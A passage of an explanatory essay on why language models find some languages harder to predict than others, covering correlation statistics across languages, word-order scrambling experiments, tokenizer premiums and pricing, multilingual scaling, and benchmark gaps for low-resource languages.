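The correlation is 0.30 when k = 3 and 0.54 when k = 5. A correlation of 0.54 would normally count as significant, but here it comes entirely from one language. Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, so the unusual language ranks first on both lists no matter how far ahead it is. If the ranks of the other 20 languages are also unrelated, Spearman's coefficient is 0.14 for any large k.

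The figures for dependency length look much like this example. They aren't proof, because a curved relationship could also make the two coefficients differ, but plotting the 21 languages would quickly settle the question.

### How wide the intervals are

Even a correlation without outliers is only an estimate of what one would find in a larger set of languages. A confidence interval shows how far off it might be, and the usual way to calculate one is the Fisher transformation. It converts the correlation r to a number z whose error is close to normally distributed:

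z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of languages. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and its endpoints are then converted back to correlations. For the 2018 correlation of 0.59 between inflectional categories and difficulty, z is 0.678 and the standard error is 1 / √18 = 0.236. The interval for z is 0.216 to 1.140, which corresponds to correlations from 0.21 to 0.81.

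| Measure and texts | Units | Languages | Spearman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional categories, Europarl, 2018 | characters | 21 | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| Inflectional categories, Europarl, 2019 | characters | 21 | 0.110 | −0.34 to 0.52 |
| Inflectional categories, Europarl, 2019 | BPE | 21 | 0.091 | −0.35 to 0.50 |
| Distinct words, Europarl | BPE | 21 | 0.005 | −0.43 to 0.44 |
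| Distinct words, Bibles | BPE | 62 | 0.751 | 0.62 to 0.84 |

The intervals are approximate and should be slightly wider for rank correlations. Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.1 in either direction takes almost 400 languages.

The 2018 and 2019 studies used the same 21 languages, so the reversal must come from the changes in models and methods. The overlap between their intervals does not show that the studies agree within the margin of error, or that the true correlation is perhaps 0.35, because the intervals describe what might happen with other languages.

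The change in the difficulty ranking need not have been dramatic. If one ranking correlates with the category counts at 0.59 and another at 0.11, the two rankings can still correlate with each other at up to

0.59 × 0.11 + √((1 − 0.59²)(1 − 0.11²)) = 0.87

Difficulty rankings from two sets of models could largely agree across the 21 languages and still lead to opposite conclusions about how inflection relates to difficulty.

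For the number of distinct words, by contrast, the intervals for the Bibles and Europarl are far apart. If the true correlation were the same in both, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 3,000 such pairs of samples.

That calculation treats the languages as independent cases, which they are not.

### Related languages

Eighteen of the 21 Europarl languages are Indo-European, including five Germanic, five Romance and five Slavic ones. Spanish and Portuguese resemble each other because both descend from Latin, and neighboring languages also borrow from each other. Koplenig and Wolfer (2023) discuss this lack of independence, traditionally called Galton's problem, in *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*.

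Suppose the Romance languages were easy to predict for some reason unrelated to inflection, such as their spelling. All five would then have low difficulty and a similar number of inflectional categories, and an ordinary correlation would count this as five pieces of evidence.

The Europarl languages belong to six branches: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Baltic, Greek and Uralic. In the worst case, each branch would provide only one independent observation, so n would be 6 instead of 21, and the interval around 0.59 would run from −0.43 to 0.95. With twelve independent observations, it would run from 0.02 to 0.87. The original result is therefore convincing only if the related languages differ from one another in independent ways.

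The Bible correlation of 0.751 also stays above zero under the same test. Even if each of the 13 language families counted only once, its interval would run from 0.34 to 0.92.

Relatedness also makes it hard to separate the effect of a grammatical type from that of a language family. Europarl's three agglutinative languages are also its only Uralic ones, so a study of Europarl alone can't distinguish the effect of agglutination from that of anything else they share. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* points out that averages by type can also hide large differences within each type. On Arnett and Bergen's MorphScore, agglutinative languages scored higher on average, but English had the second-highest score of all 22 languages, and five fusional languages scored above Turkish, which is agglutinative.

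### Samples of thousands of languages

Using many more languages can narrow the intervals. *A large quantitative analysis of written language* (Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer, 2023) uses 6,513 documents in 2,069 languages, about 3.5 billion words in total, to test an old assumption in linguistics that all languages are equally complex.

Their main model was Prediction by Partial Matching (PPM), a compression method that predicts each symbol, here either a word or a character, from up to 32 preceding ones. PPM's predictions improve as it processes more text, so the researchers compressed longer and longer parts of each document and extended the resulting curve to estimate the entropy rate, the number of bits per symbol that would still be needed with unlimited text.

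They reasoned that if all languages were equally complex, any differences in entropy rate within one collection of texts would be accidental and should not reappear in another. They compared the rankings from all 764 pairs of collections that shared at least five languages. For both words and characters, about 96% of the correlations were positive, compared with the half expected by chance. The table shows the median correlations in the main test and several checks.

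| Comparison | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| All collections | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Fully parallel collections only | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Latin script only | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Allowing for language family, region and country | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| A lemmatized text in 16 languages against the other collections | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Old Testaments, stronger compression program, against the other collections | 0.84 | 0.63 |
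| Sounds from Bible recordings against written collections | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Relatedness explains only a small part of the agreement, and the ranking of the 16 languages was still similar after lemmatization. The result for speech is weak, and Koplenig and colleagues call it preliminary because it comes from only 29 languages.

The rankings are clearly stable, but they are based on bits per symbol, which depends on spelling and on where a language puts its spaces. A language that spells a sound with four letters does so in parliamentary debates, film subtitles and scripture, so its bits per character would be low in every collection even if it needed as many bits as other languages for the same content. The stability is therefore good evidence that languages differ in how much information each symbol carries, but much weaker evidence that they differ in total difficulty.

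*Human languages trade off complexity against efficiency* (Koplenig, Wolfer and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same institute, reports that languages with higher entropy rates tend to need fewer symbols for the same message. In the 2018 Europarl models, for example, Estonian needed 36% more bits per character than Portuguese, but its text was 19% shorter, so its total was only 10% higher (1.36 × 0.81 = 1.10). Such a trade-off makes total bits more equal across languages than bits per symbol, though in this example it doesn't remove the gap.

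*Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages*, a meta-analysis of complexity measurements in 44 languages, concludes that their equal overall complexity is largely confirmed. Finnish, Latin and Turkish tended to have complex words and simpler syntax, while Chinese, Hindi and Spanish showed the reverse. This does not directly contradict the larger study, because the meta-analysis combines measures of separate parts of grammar. Its support for equal complexity also calls for caution, for the same reason as Arnett and Bergen's p-value of 0.077.

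Koplenig and Wolfer asked how quickly models learn a language rather than how well they predict it after training. They first used 3,853 documents in 1,293 languages, but most languages had fewer than four documents and many documents were short, so they repeated the test on parallel Bibles, with 5,000 New Testament verses in 504 languages and 15,000 Old Testament verses in 138. They trained seven models, from simple n-gram models to a transformer with 6.45 million parameters, on growing shares of the verses. They counted a language as hard to learn if a model's predictions kept improving a lot as more text was added, since a model should need little text to reach its best level on an easy language.

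They accounted for relatedness with a regression that uses a family tree of languages. An ordinary regression treats the errors for any two languages as unrelated. This one treats them as more alike the more recently the two languages split, so Danish and Swedish together count for less than Danish and Quechua. A second regression also accounted for geographical distance.

Languages with more speakers were harder for the models to learn. This surprised the researchers because, according to an influential hypothesis, languages with many speakers become simpler because many adults learn them. The relationship appeared in every model except the smaller transformer on the New Testament. In the family-tree regression, the number of speakers explained about 8% of the variance in learning difficulty on the New Testament and 22% on the Old Testament.

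This correlation falls well short of showing a cause. A larger sample reduces the risk of a chance result, but it doesn't remove other differences between large and small languages. For example, translators of Bibles into small languages may have learned the language as adults and written it more simply. Koplenig and Wolfer tried to control for effects of translation, climate and the number of countries where a language is spoken, but no study can control for every difference.

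These studies also leave the question about inflection open, since they relate difficulty to the number of speakers instead of to grammar. Both the 2,069-language study and the one on learning suggest testing this with Grambank, a recent global database of grammatical features. With several hundred languages, such a test could detect correlations that Europarl has too few languages to show.

### Changing one property at a time

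The other approach is to alter a real language and train a model on each version. The words and content stay the same, so researchers can compare the altered text directly with the original, and relatedness between languages doesn't affect that comparison.

Mayer Martins and colleagues did this with word order. They needed a way to scramble sentences by degrees, and used a formula for the probability of each possible order π:

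P(π) = exp(−θ × d(π)) / Z

Here d(π) is the number of swaps between neighboring words needed to restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away from "the robot paints the cat", so at θ = 1 its probability is exp(−2), or about 14%, of the original's. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, while a large positive θ keeps the original order and a large negative θ reverses it.

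Scrambling each sentence in its own random order would add information to the text, so even a perfect model would need more bits to predict it. The experiment avoided this by using one randomly drawn order for all sentences of the same length. Anyone who knows the orders can undo the scrambling, so the entropy of the text stays almost the same. Nearly all the extra surprisal must then come from the model's failure to predict what is predictable in principle. Correlations across natural languages can't separate this failure from the entropy of the text itself.

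In all ten languages, surprisal rose as word order became more irregular. Reversing whole sentences had almost no effect. The researchers expected scrambling to affect languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, less than languages with fixed order, such as English and French, but found no significant difference (p = 0.55). With five languages in each group, this is weak evidence that scrambling affects both groups equally. The test they used reaches significance only if the languages from one group are more affected in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings between the groups.

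Vocabulary statistics predicted the surprisals much better, but testing the formula on one left-out language at a time does not fully remove the effect of relatedness between languages. Mayer Martins and colleagues' sample still included Estonian when they left out Finnish, and French when they left out Portuguese.

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained small GPT-2 models on natural and scrambled versions of parallel text in twelve languages from four families. The natural version had the lowest perplexity in eleven languages. In Italian, swapping every two neighboring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. The scrambling moved subwords, which can break words up. When Mayer Martins and colleagues compared this with moving whole words, moving subwords did more damage, especially in Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, which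 tend to have more subwords per word. Differences between languages in how much scrambling hurts prediction can therefore reflect the tokenizer as well as the grammar.

Yang and colleagues also compared the natural languages with one another. Across eleven languages, excluding Chinese, they found a correlation of 0.564 between perplexity and the number of tokens per word, which they used as a proxy for morphological complexity. Because the p-value was 0.076, they took this as a sign that morphology has no substantial effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Perplexity is also a poor measure for comparing languages.

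Another of their experiments shows that an alteration can change more than intended. In English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, they rearranged only the words within noun phrases. All five fixed orders they tried had lower average perplexity than the natural text, including the two that linguists have not found in any language, one of which produced "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity fell even when the software enforced English's own usual order throughout the English text. Natural English allows exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". Enforcing a fixed order removes such variation, so the altered languages contained less information and were easier for any model to predict.

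Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions, while languages that put it after the object, like Japanese, usually have postpositions. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) reversed one such pairing at a time, so that one version of English had "the house in" instead of "in the house". They made the corresponding changes to Japanese so that they wouldn't mistake a general preference for one word order for an effect of breaking the pattern. Models often learned the altered versions more slowly, although they ended up about as good on some measures.

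Some of that slowness could come from mistakes in the altered text. The software relied on automatic grammatical analysis, and in English it found only about 82% of the phrases it should have reversed for the preposition test. If the missed 18% were random, even a perfect model would need up to 0.68 bits per phrase to predict the order. Real errors are probably more regular, and human judges rated the altered sentences 4.7 out of 5. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out errors as an explanation.

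All of these experiments change word order, while the longest-running dispute is about inflection. The closest equivalent for inflection is still the lemmatization test of 2018, which removed information along with the endings. A reversible change would avoid that loss. For example, one could attach English prepositions and possessives to the following noun, so that "in my books" became a single word, as in Finnish. The altered text would have the same entropy as the original, so any extra bits would come from the model. Repeating this with character, BPE and Morfessor segmentation, and with different amounts of text, would test the effect of packing more into each word without comparing natural languages.

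## What this means for unequal performance across languages

Most of the experiments so far trained a separate small model for each language. Commercial systems instead train one large model on many languages, usually with a single tokenizer and far more text in English than in any other language. Such a model can work less well for speakers of Khmer or Quechua than for speakers of English for four reasons. Their language may need more bits for the same content, the training data may include less of it, the shared tokenizer may split it into more tokens, and it has to share the network's limited capacity with other languages.

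Difficulty at equal content is probably the smallest of these problems, since the hardest Bible translation needed only about 50% more bits than the easiest. Researchers measure the other three in tokens, computation and test scores rather than bits, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but some differ between languages by a factor of ten or more.

### The same message in more tokens

A shared tokenizer trained mostly on English text stores common English words as single tokens but splits words from languages with little training text into fragments. A language's token premium is the number of tokens in its version of a text divided by the number in the English version. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found premiums of up to 15 in 2023, and Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues linked them to higher prices, but newer tokenizers have changed the figures considerably.

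*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The table gives the premiums for some of the tokenizers.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
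| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Khmer needs about six times as many tokens with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's Gemma 3, so the language itself can't explain most of its premium with Mistral's. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, found the same sixfold difference between providers on other Khmer sentences.

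The premium combines the length of a text in bytes with how many bytes each token covers:

token premium = byte premium × (bytes per English token / bytes per token in the language)

Khmer has a byte premium of about 3.9, so for Mistral's tokenizer the second factor is 14.32 / 3.9 = 3.7. If an English token covers four or five bytes, a Khmer token covers little more than one. Since each Khmer letter takes three bytes, the tokenizer splits most letters into pieces. For Gemma 3, the second factor is only 0.6 because its Khmer tokens cover more bytes than its English ones, which offsets part of the byte premium.

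A language written in the Latin alphabet can still have a high premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared translations of programming lessons, and Yoruba had the highest premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer, at 2.37, ahead of languages such as Bengali and Tamil that have their own scripts. Yoruba marks tones with accents, which may be one reason. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) used the same tokenizer, o200k, on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found premiums of 3.1 for Yoruba and 6.8 for Amharic. The two Yoruba figures show that a premium can vary a good deal with the kind of text.

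Suppose a company sends Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro an English document of 100,000 tokens, and then translations of it. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 per million for longer ones. The figures in the table are based on Serval's assumption that the model splits text the way Gemma 3 does. The last column shows how much content fits into a context window of 128,000 tokens, measured by the length of the English version.

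| Language | Tokens | Price of the input | Content that fits, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100,000 | $0.20 | 128,000 |
| Hindi | 134,000 | $0.27 | 96,000 |
| French | 141,000 | $0.28 | 91,000 |
| Tahitian | 222,000 | $0.89 | 58,000 |
| Khmer | 243,000 | $0.97 | 53,000 |

The Khmer version has 2.4 times as many tokens as the English one but costs almost five times as much, because it crosses the price threshold. Languages with smaller token premiums reach the threshold in long conversations. Serval simulated a program that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each turn and resends the whole history. The program crossed the threshold at turn 29 in French and turn 41 in English. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

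A higher premium also slows the model down. The model generates one token at a time, so the same answer takes about 2.4 times as many steps in Khmer as in English. In standard attention layers, the computation for processing a prompt grows with the square of its length, so the Khmer document requires about six times as much (2.43² = 5.9). The user's delay grows by less than six times, because attention is only part of the total computation and many systems use shortcuts.

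A tokenizer can have a low premium and still produce many tokens. The tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 5 models has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's, but it splits the English sentences into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers produce 52,000 to 54,000. Customers choosing between providers therefore have to compare the cost of whole documents.

### Many languages in one network

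A model can also predict a language less well because it has to learn others at the same time, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained 8,454 small transformers, each on one target language and ten added languages. They kept the target language's tokenizer fixed, so any change in performance had to come from the added text. They expressed each change as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect on a model trained only on that language.

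When models had only 1 million tokens of the target language, adding text from similar languages helped, at best, as much as adding 33% more target-language text. When they had 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target-language text for the largest models, or 88% for the smallest. The largest models had only 45 million parameters, so it remains unclear how much capacity larger models would need to avoid this harm.

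Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended this work to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They described the loss on a language with this formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of training languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term comes from the model's limited size, and the third from the limited amount of text.

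Longpre and colleagues estimated φ as 0.11 and ψ as −0.04. Going from one language to 50, with the same model size and text per language, therefore raises the second term by 54% (50^0.11 = 1.54) and lowers the third by 14%. Adding languages leaves less capacity for each, but training on one language can also improve predictions in another. This improvement is more likely when the languages share a script or belong to the same family.

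To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original amount. Training four separate models would take 4 times the original amount, so sharing one network saves little computation in training. However, one somewhat larger network is easier to store and run than four.

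The formula assumes that every language has the same amount of text, but the amounts usually differ widely. Burkert and colleagues estimate that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Finnish 0.37%. ATLAS's figures imply that β is about 0.15, so cutting a language's text to a hundredth roughly doubles the third term. For many languages, a shortage of text is therefore likely to hurt performance more than sharing the network with other languages does.

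### How the models of 2026 score

Average scores on multilingual tests are now high, but they can hide large gaps between languages. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* relayed Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. The reported scores were 93.2% on GMMLU, a set of translated exam questions, 92.9% on MILU, which covers Indian languages, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses questions originally written in each language.

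Scores for individual languages are also hard to compare. *Apples to Apples?* points out that equal scores on two tests, each originally written in its own language, don't show equal performance, because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty. Translated tests keep the questions the same, but translators can introduce errors, and some questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture.

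M-GATE avoids part of this problem by having a model translate the same English sentences into each language and then back into English. Three smaller models, which only need to process English, then compare the result with the original and rate how much of the meaning is preserved. On a sample of 300 translations, their average rating had a correlation of 0.78 with that of three professional linguists, and the agreement was as good for languages with little text as for the rest.

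Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. On the 50 hardest sentences, scored from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.89 in Portuguese, 0.88 in German and 0.87 in French, but 0.31 in Guarani, 0.30 in Quechua and 0.29 in Fijian. The gap is shrinking as newer models improve most in the languages with the least text. Between the earliest and latest models tested, the trend rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten languages with the least text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the ten best-supported languages. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the ten languages with the least text.

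Scores were generally higher for languages with more text available. Across the 29 target languages, they correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, which accounts for about 74% of the variance. Burkert and colleagues checked whether related languages had inflated this result. The correlation was 0.89 when they averaged the scores within each language family, 0.86 among the Indo-European languages alone, and 0.84 without them.

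Word structure seems to matter much less. Quechua and Fijian are both rare on the web and have almost the same score, although Quechua builds very long words and Fijian has little inflection. Maltese is also rare on the web and inflects many words internally, as Arabic does, but it scores about 0.74. It is an official language of the European Union, so it has far more professionally translated text than its share of web pages suggests. Three languages are too few to rule out an effect of word structure, but any effect must be small compared with the threefold difference between German and Fijian.

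However, the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. Languages that are rare on the web also tend to have high token premiums and get less attention from developers after the initial training. Translating from English into a similar language and back may also be easier for any translator.

*Apples to Apples?* found a similar pattern using surprisal. Its tests included BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers published how much of its training text was in each language. On parallel sentences in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, BLOOM's total surprisal ranked the languages by their share of that text. Perplexity ranked Russian first, although the training text contained very little Russian.

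### Whether the gaps are intrinsic

Shani and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026 and concluded that performance gaps "rarely reflect intrinsic modeling complexity". They attribute the gaps to tokenizers and encodings, interference within shared networks, and unequal amounts of training content. This conclusion is reasonable for commercial systems. The same Khmer text can take six times as many tokens with one tokenizer as with another. Translation scores also rise with the amount of available text, which varies between languages much more than measured difficulty does.

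But the survey also applies the conclusion to morphology and vocabulary, where its evidence is weaker. The best support comes from Park and colleagues' experiments, in which Morfessor's units weakened the association between case endings and surprisal but didn't remove it.

Other citations support the survey's claims less well. Besides Arnett and Bergen's inconclusive comparison, it cites *A Bit of a Problem* for the claim that sampling text by content narrows gaps between languages, but that paper's check on performance had no significant result. It also cites a 2021 study by Phillip Rust and colleagues, which shows that better tokenizers explain part of the gap between monolingual and multilingual models. That study compares two models on the same language, so it doesn't show that different languages would be equally hard with good tokenizers.

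The survey also misreports Mielke and colleagues. It presents head-POS entropy as a good predictor of difficulty, although they found almost no correlation on Europarl. It also describes measures of dependency distance as unstudied in this context, but Mielke and colleagues tested dependency length in the same paper.

The Europarl and Bible experiments are the best test of the broader claim that languages would be equally hard to predict if design choices did not create gaps between them. Each language had its own model, trained on the same content, so neither interference between languages nor unequal data could affect the results, yet the languages still differed. Poor tokenization or an unsuitable network may account for much of the remaining difference, and translators' style accounts for some of it. The survey shows that design choices can create large gaps, but it does not establish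 the broader claim.

### Why lower surprisal need not mean better answers

Even if every language had the same surprisal, models could be more useful in some languages than in others. Surprisal is summed over the whole text, while a task may depend on a single word. Suppose a model translating a medicine label gives "before meals" and "after meals" a probability of one half each. Its surprisal is one bit higher than that of a model that gives the correct word a probability of one. In a sentence of 100 bits, that is a difference of 1%, but the instruction will be wrong half the time. Another model might reduce its surprisal by ten bits by learning to spell the medicine's name and still get the instruction wrong.

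A model also lowers its surprisal by predicting what people actually write, including their mistakes. M-GATE tests this with single sentences, half of them ungrammatical. Linguists chose the sentences because at least two models had misjudged them. Of the 53 models, 29 scored no better than chance, even though several of them translated well. Native speakers often make many of these errors, so Burkert and colleagues suggest that models accept them because they are common in the training text. Models did much better on ordinary errors, so the result does not mean that they lack a general sense of grammar.

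Even among models of the same language, lower surprisal does not always come with more accurate answers. When Wang and colleagues ran the layers of their subword models four times, the models answered questions more accurately than byte models at every size tested, although the byte models still had slightly lower surprisal per byte.

Training after the prediction stage can widen the performance gap between languages. Developers teach models to follow instructions, and test them, far more thoroughly in languages such as English and Japanese than in Fijian. A model may therefore serve speakers of one language better than speakers of another, even if the two languages had equal surprisal before this later training.

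### Tokenizers built for parity

The most direct remedy for high token premiums is to train the tokenizer on more text in other languages. Serval tested this with tokenizers of 50,000 units, each trained on 48 MB of French and English parliamentary speeches. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and made English texts 3.8% longer. A modest share therefore gave most of the benefit, but a tokenizer for a hundred languages has to divide its vocabulary among far more than two.

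*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes the merging procedure itself. It gives preference to merges that shorten texts in the languages it compresses worst, whereas ordinary BPE always merges the most frequent pair, which favors languages with a lot of text. In the paper's tests, language models with the parity-aware tokenizer had higher average task scores than models with ordinary BPE in 14 of 22 languages and lower scores in six, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error. If the direction of each change were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The new tokenizer therefore neither clearly harmed nor clearly improved performance. Its likely benefit is shorter texts in languages with high premiums, though texts become somewhat longer in the languages that lose units.

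The token premium alone is a poor target, because it also falls when a tokenizer splits English into more tokens. Câmara reports that Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has a premium 24% lower for Guarani and Quechua than the best of six widely used tokenizers. But Tucano's tokenizer uses only 0.64 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, so it evidently splits English into many pieces. The lower premiums may reflect only this increase in English tokens, and checking that would require total token counts. Tucano also replaces up to half of a text in some non-Latin scripts with an "unknown" symbol.

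Changing the tokenizer of a finished model takes a lot of computation, because the stored numbers for every new unit must be trained. When Serval added 24,269 French units to Qwen3's tokenizer, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### Other encodings and models that read bytes

MYTE, which Tomasz Limisiewicz and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces UTF-8 with an encoding based on morphemes. UTF-8 uses three bytes for every Khmer letter, however common. MYTE assigns short codes to frequent word parts in each language, so a common Khmer word part can take fewer bytes than its letters would in UTF-8. Shani and colleagues recommend such encodings but give no figures for their effect on performance.

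In research on compute-optimal tokenization, doubling the bytes in English text with padding raised the bits a model needed by only 2.5%. A more compact encoding should therefore shorten texts and save computation, but it probably won't improve prediction much if the model can already group bytes into suitable units. However, it requires finding word pieces for every language in advance, which takes text that the smallest languages may not have. Existing models would also need retraining, and software would have to convert all text to the new codes and back.

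Models that read bytes directly don't need a tokenizer, so they don't perform worse on a language because its words are missing from a vocabulary. But they still face a byte premium, since some languages need more bytes than others to express the same content. Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026), in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, measured the same sentences in 13 languages and found that Hindi needed 2.59 times as many bytes as English, while Chinese needed slightly fewer than English. Hindi's byte premium is well below its token premium of 4.56 with Qwen3's tokenizer, but above its 1.34 with Gemma 3's. For Khmer, reading bytes would likewise be better than using Mistral's tokenizer but worse than using Google's.

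The main drawback of byte models is that their sequences are longer. Ziegler and colleagues' English sentences were about three times as long in bytes as in tokens (129 against 42 units), which helps explain why byte models predict worse than subword models for the same amount of computation. But Wang and colleagues' byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6% on a test of manipulating letters and words, compared with 76.4% for the subword model. They also sped up text generation by having a small model predict several bytes ahead. The large model accepted 3.4 times as many predictions in a row as with subwords, which makes up for much of the difference in length.

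The best input also depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained very small models and compressed each sentence into a short list of numbers. Bytes worked best for matching a sentence with its translation, and tokens for recognizing its topic.

### Sampling by content

Developers can also balance training text so that each language has the same amount of content. If a model uses Mistral's tokenizer and trains on the same number of tokens for each language, Khmer gets only 7% as much content as English (1 / 14.32). With equal bytes, it gets 26% (1 / 3.9). Matching the content would require 3.9 times as many bytes of Khmer as English.

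Shani and colleagues recommend this, but they report no effect size, and no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect. The drawback is that Khmer would take up 14 times as many tokens of the training budget as English, leaving less for other languages unless the total budget grows.

For many languages, the additional text doesn't exist, so a model can only read the same text again. Longpre and colleagues estimate how much repeated text is worth. If a language has U tokens of distinct text and the model trains on D tokens of it in total, with D larger than U, then

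effective text = U × (1 + (1 − exp(−λ × (D/U − 1))) / λ)

The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses value. With an illustrative value of 0.5, training on a text four times is worth as much as training once on 2.55 times as much distinct text, and more repetition cannot raise this figure above 3. In the experiments, models of Hindi and Swahili already showed diminishing returns from repetition, and both languages have far more text online than Fijian or Quechua.
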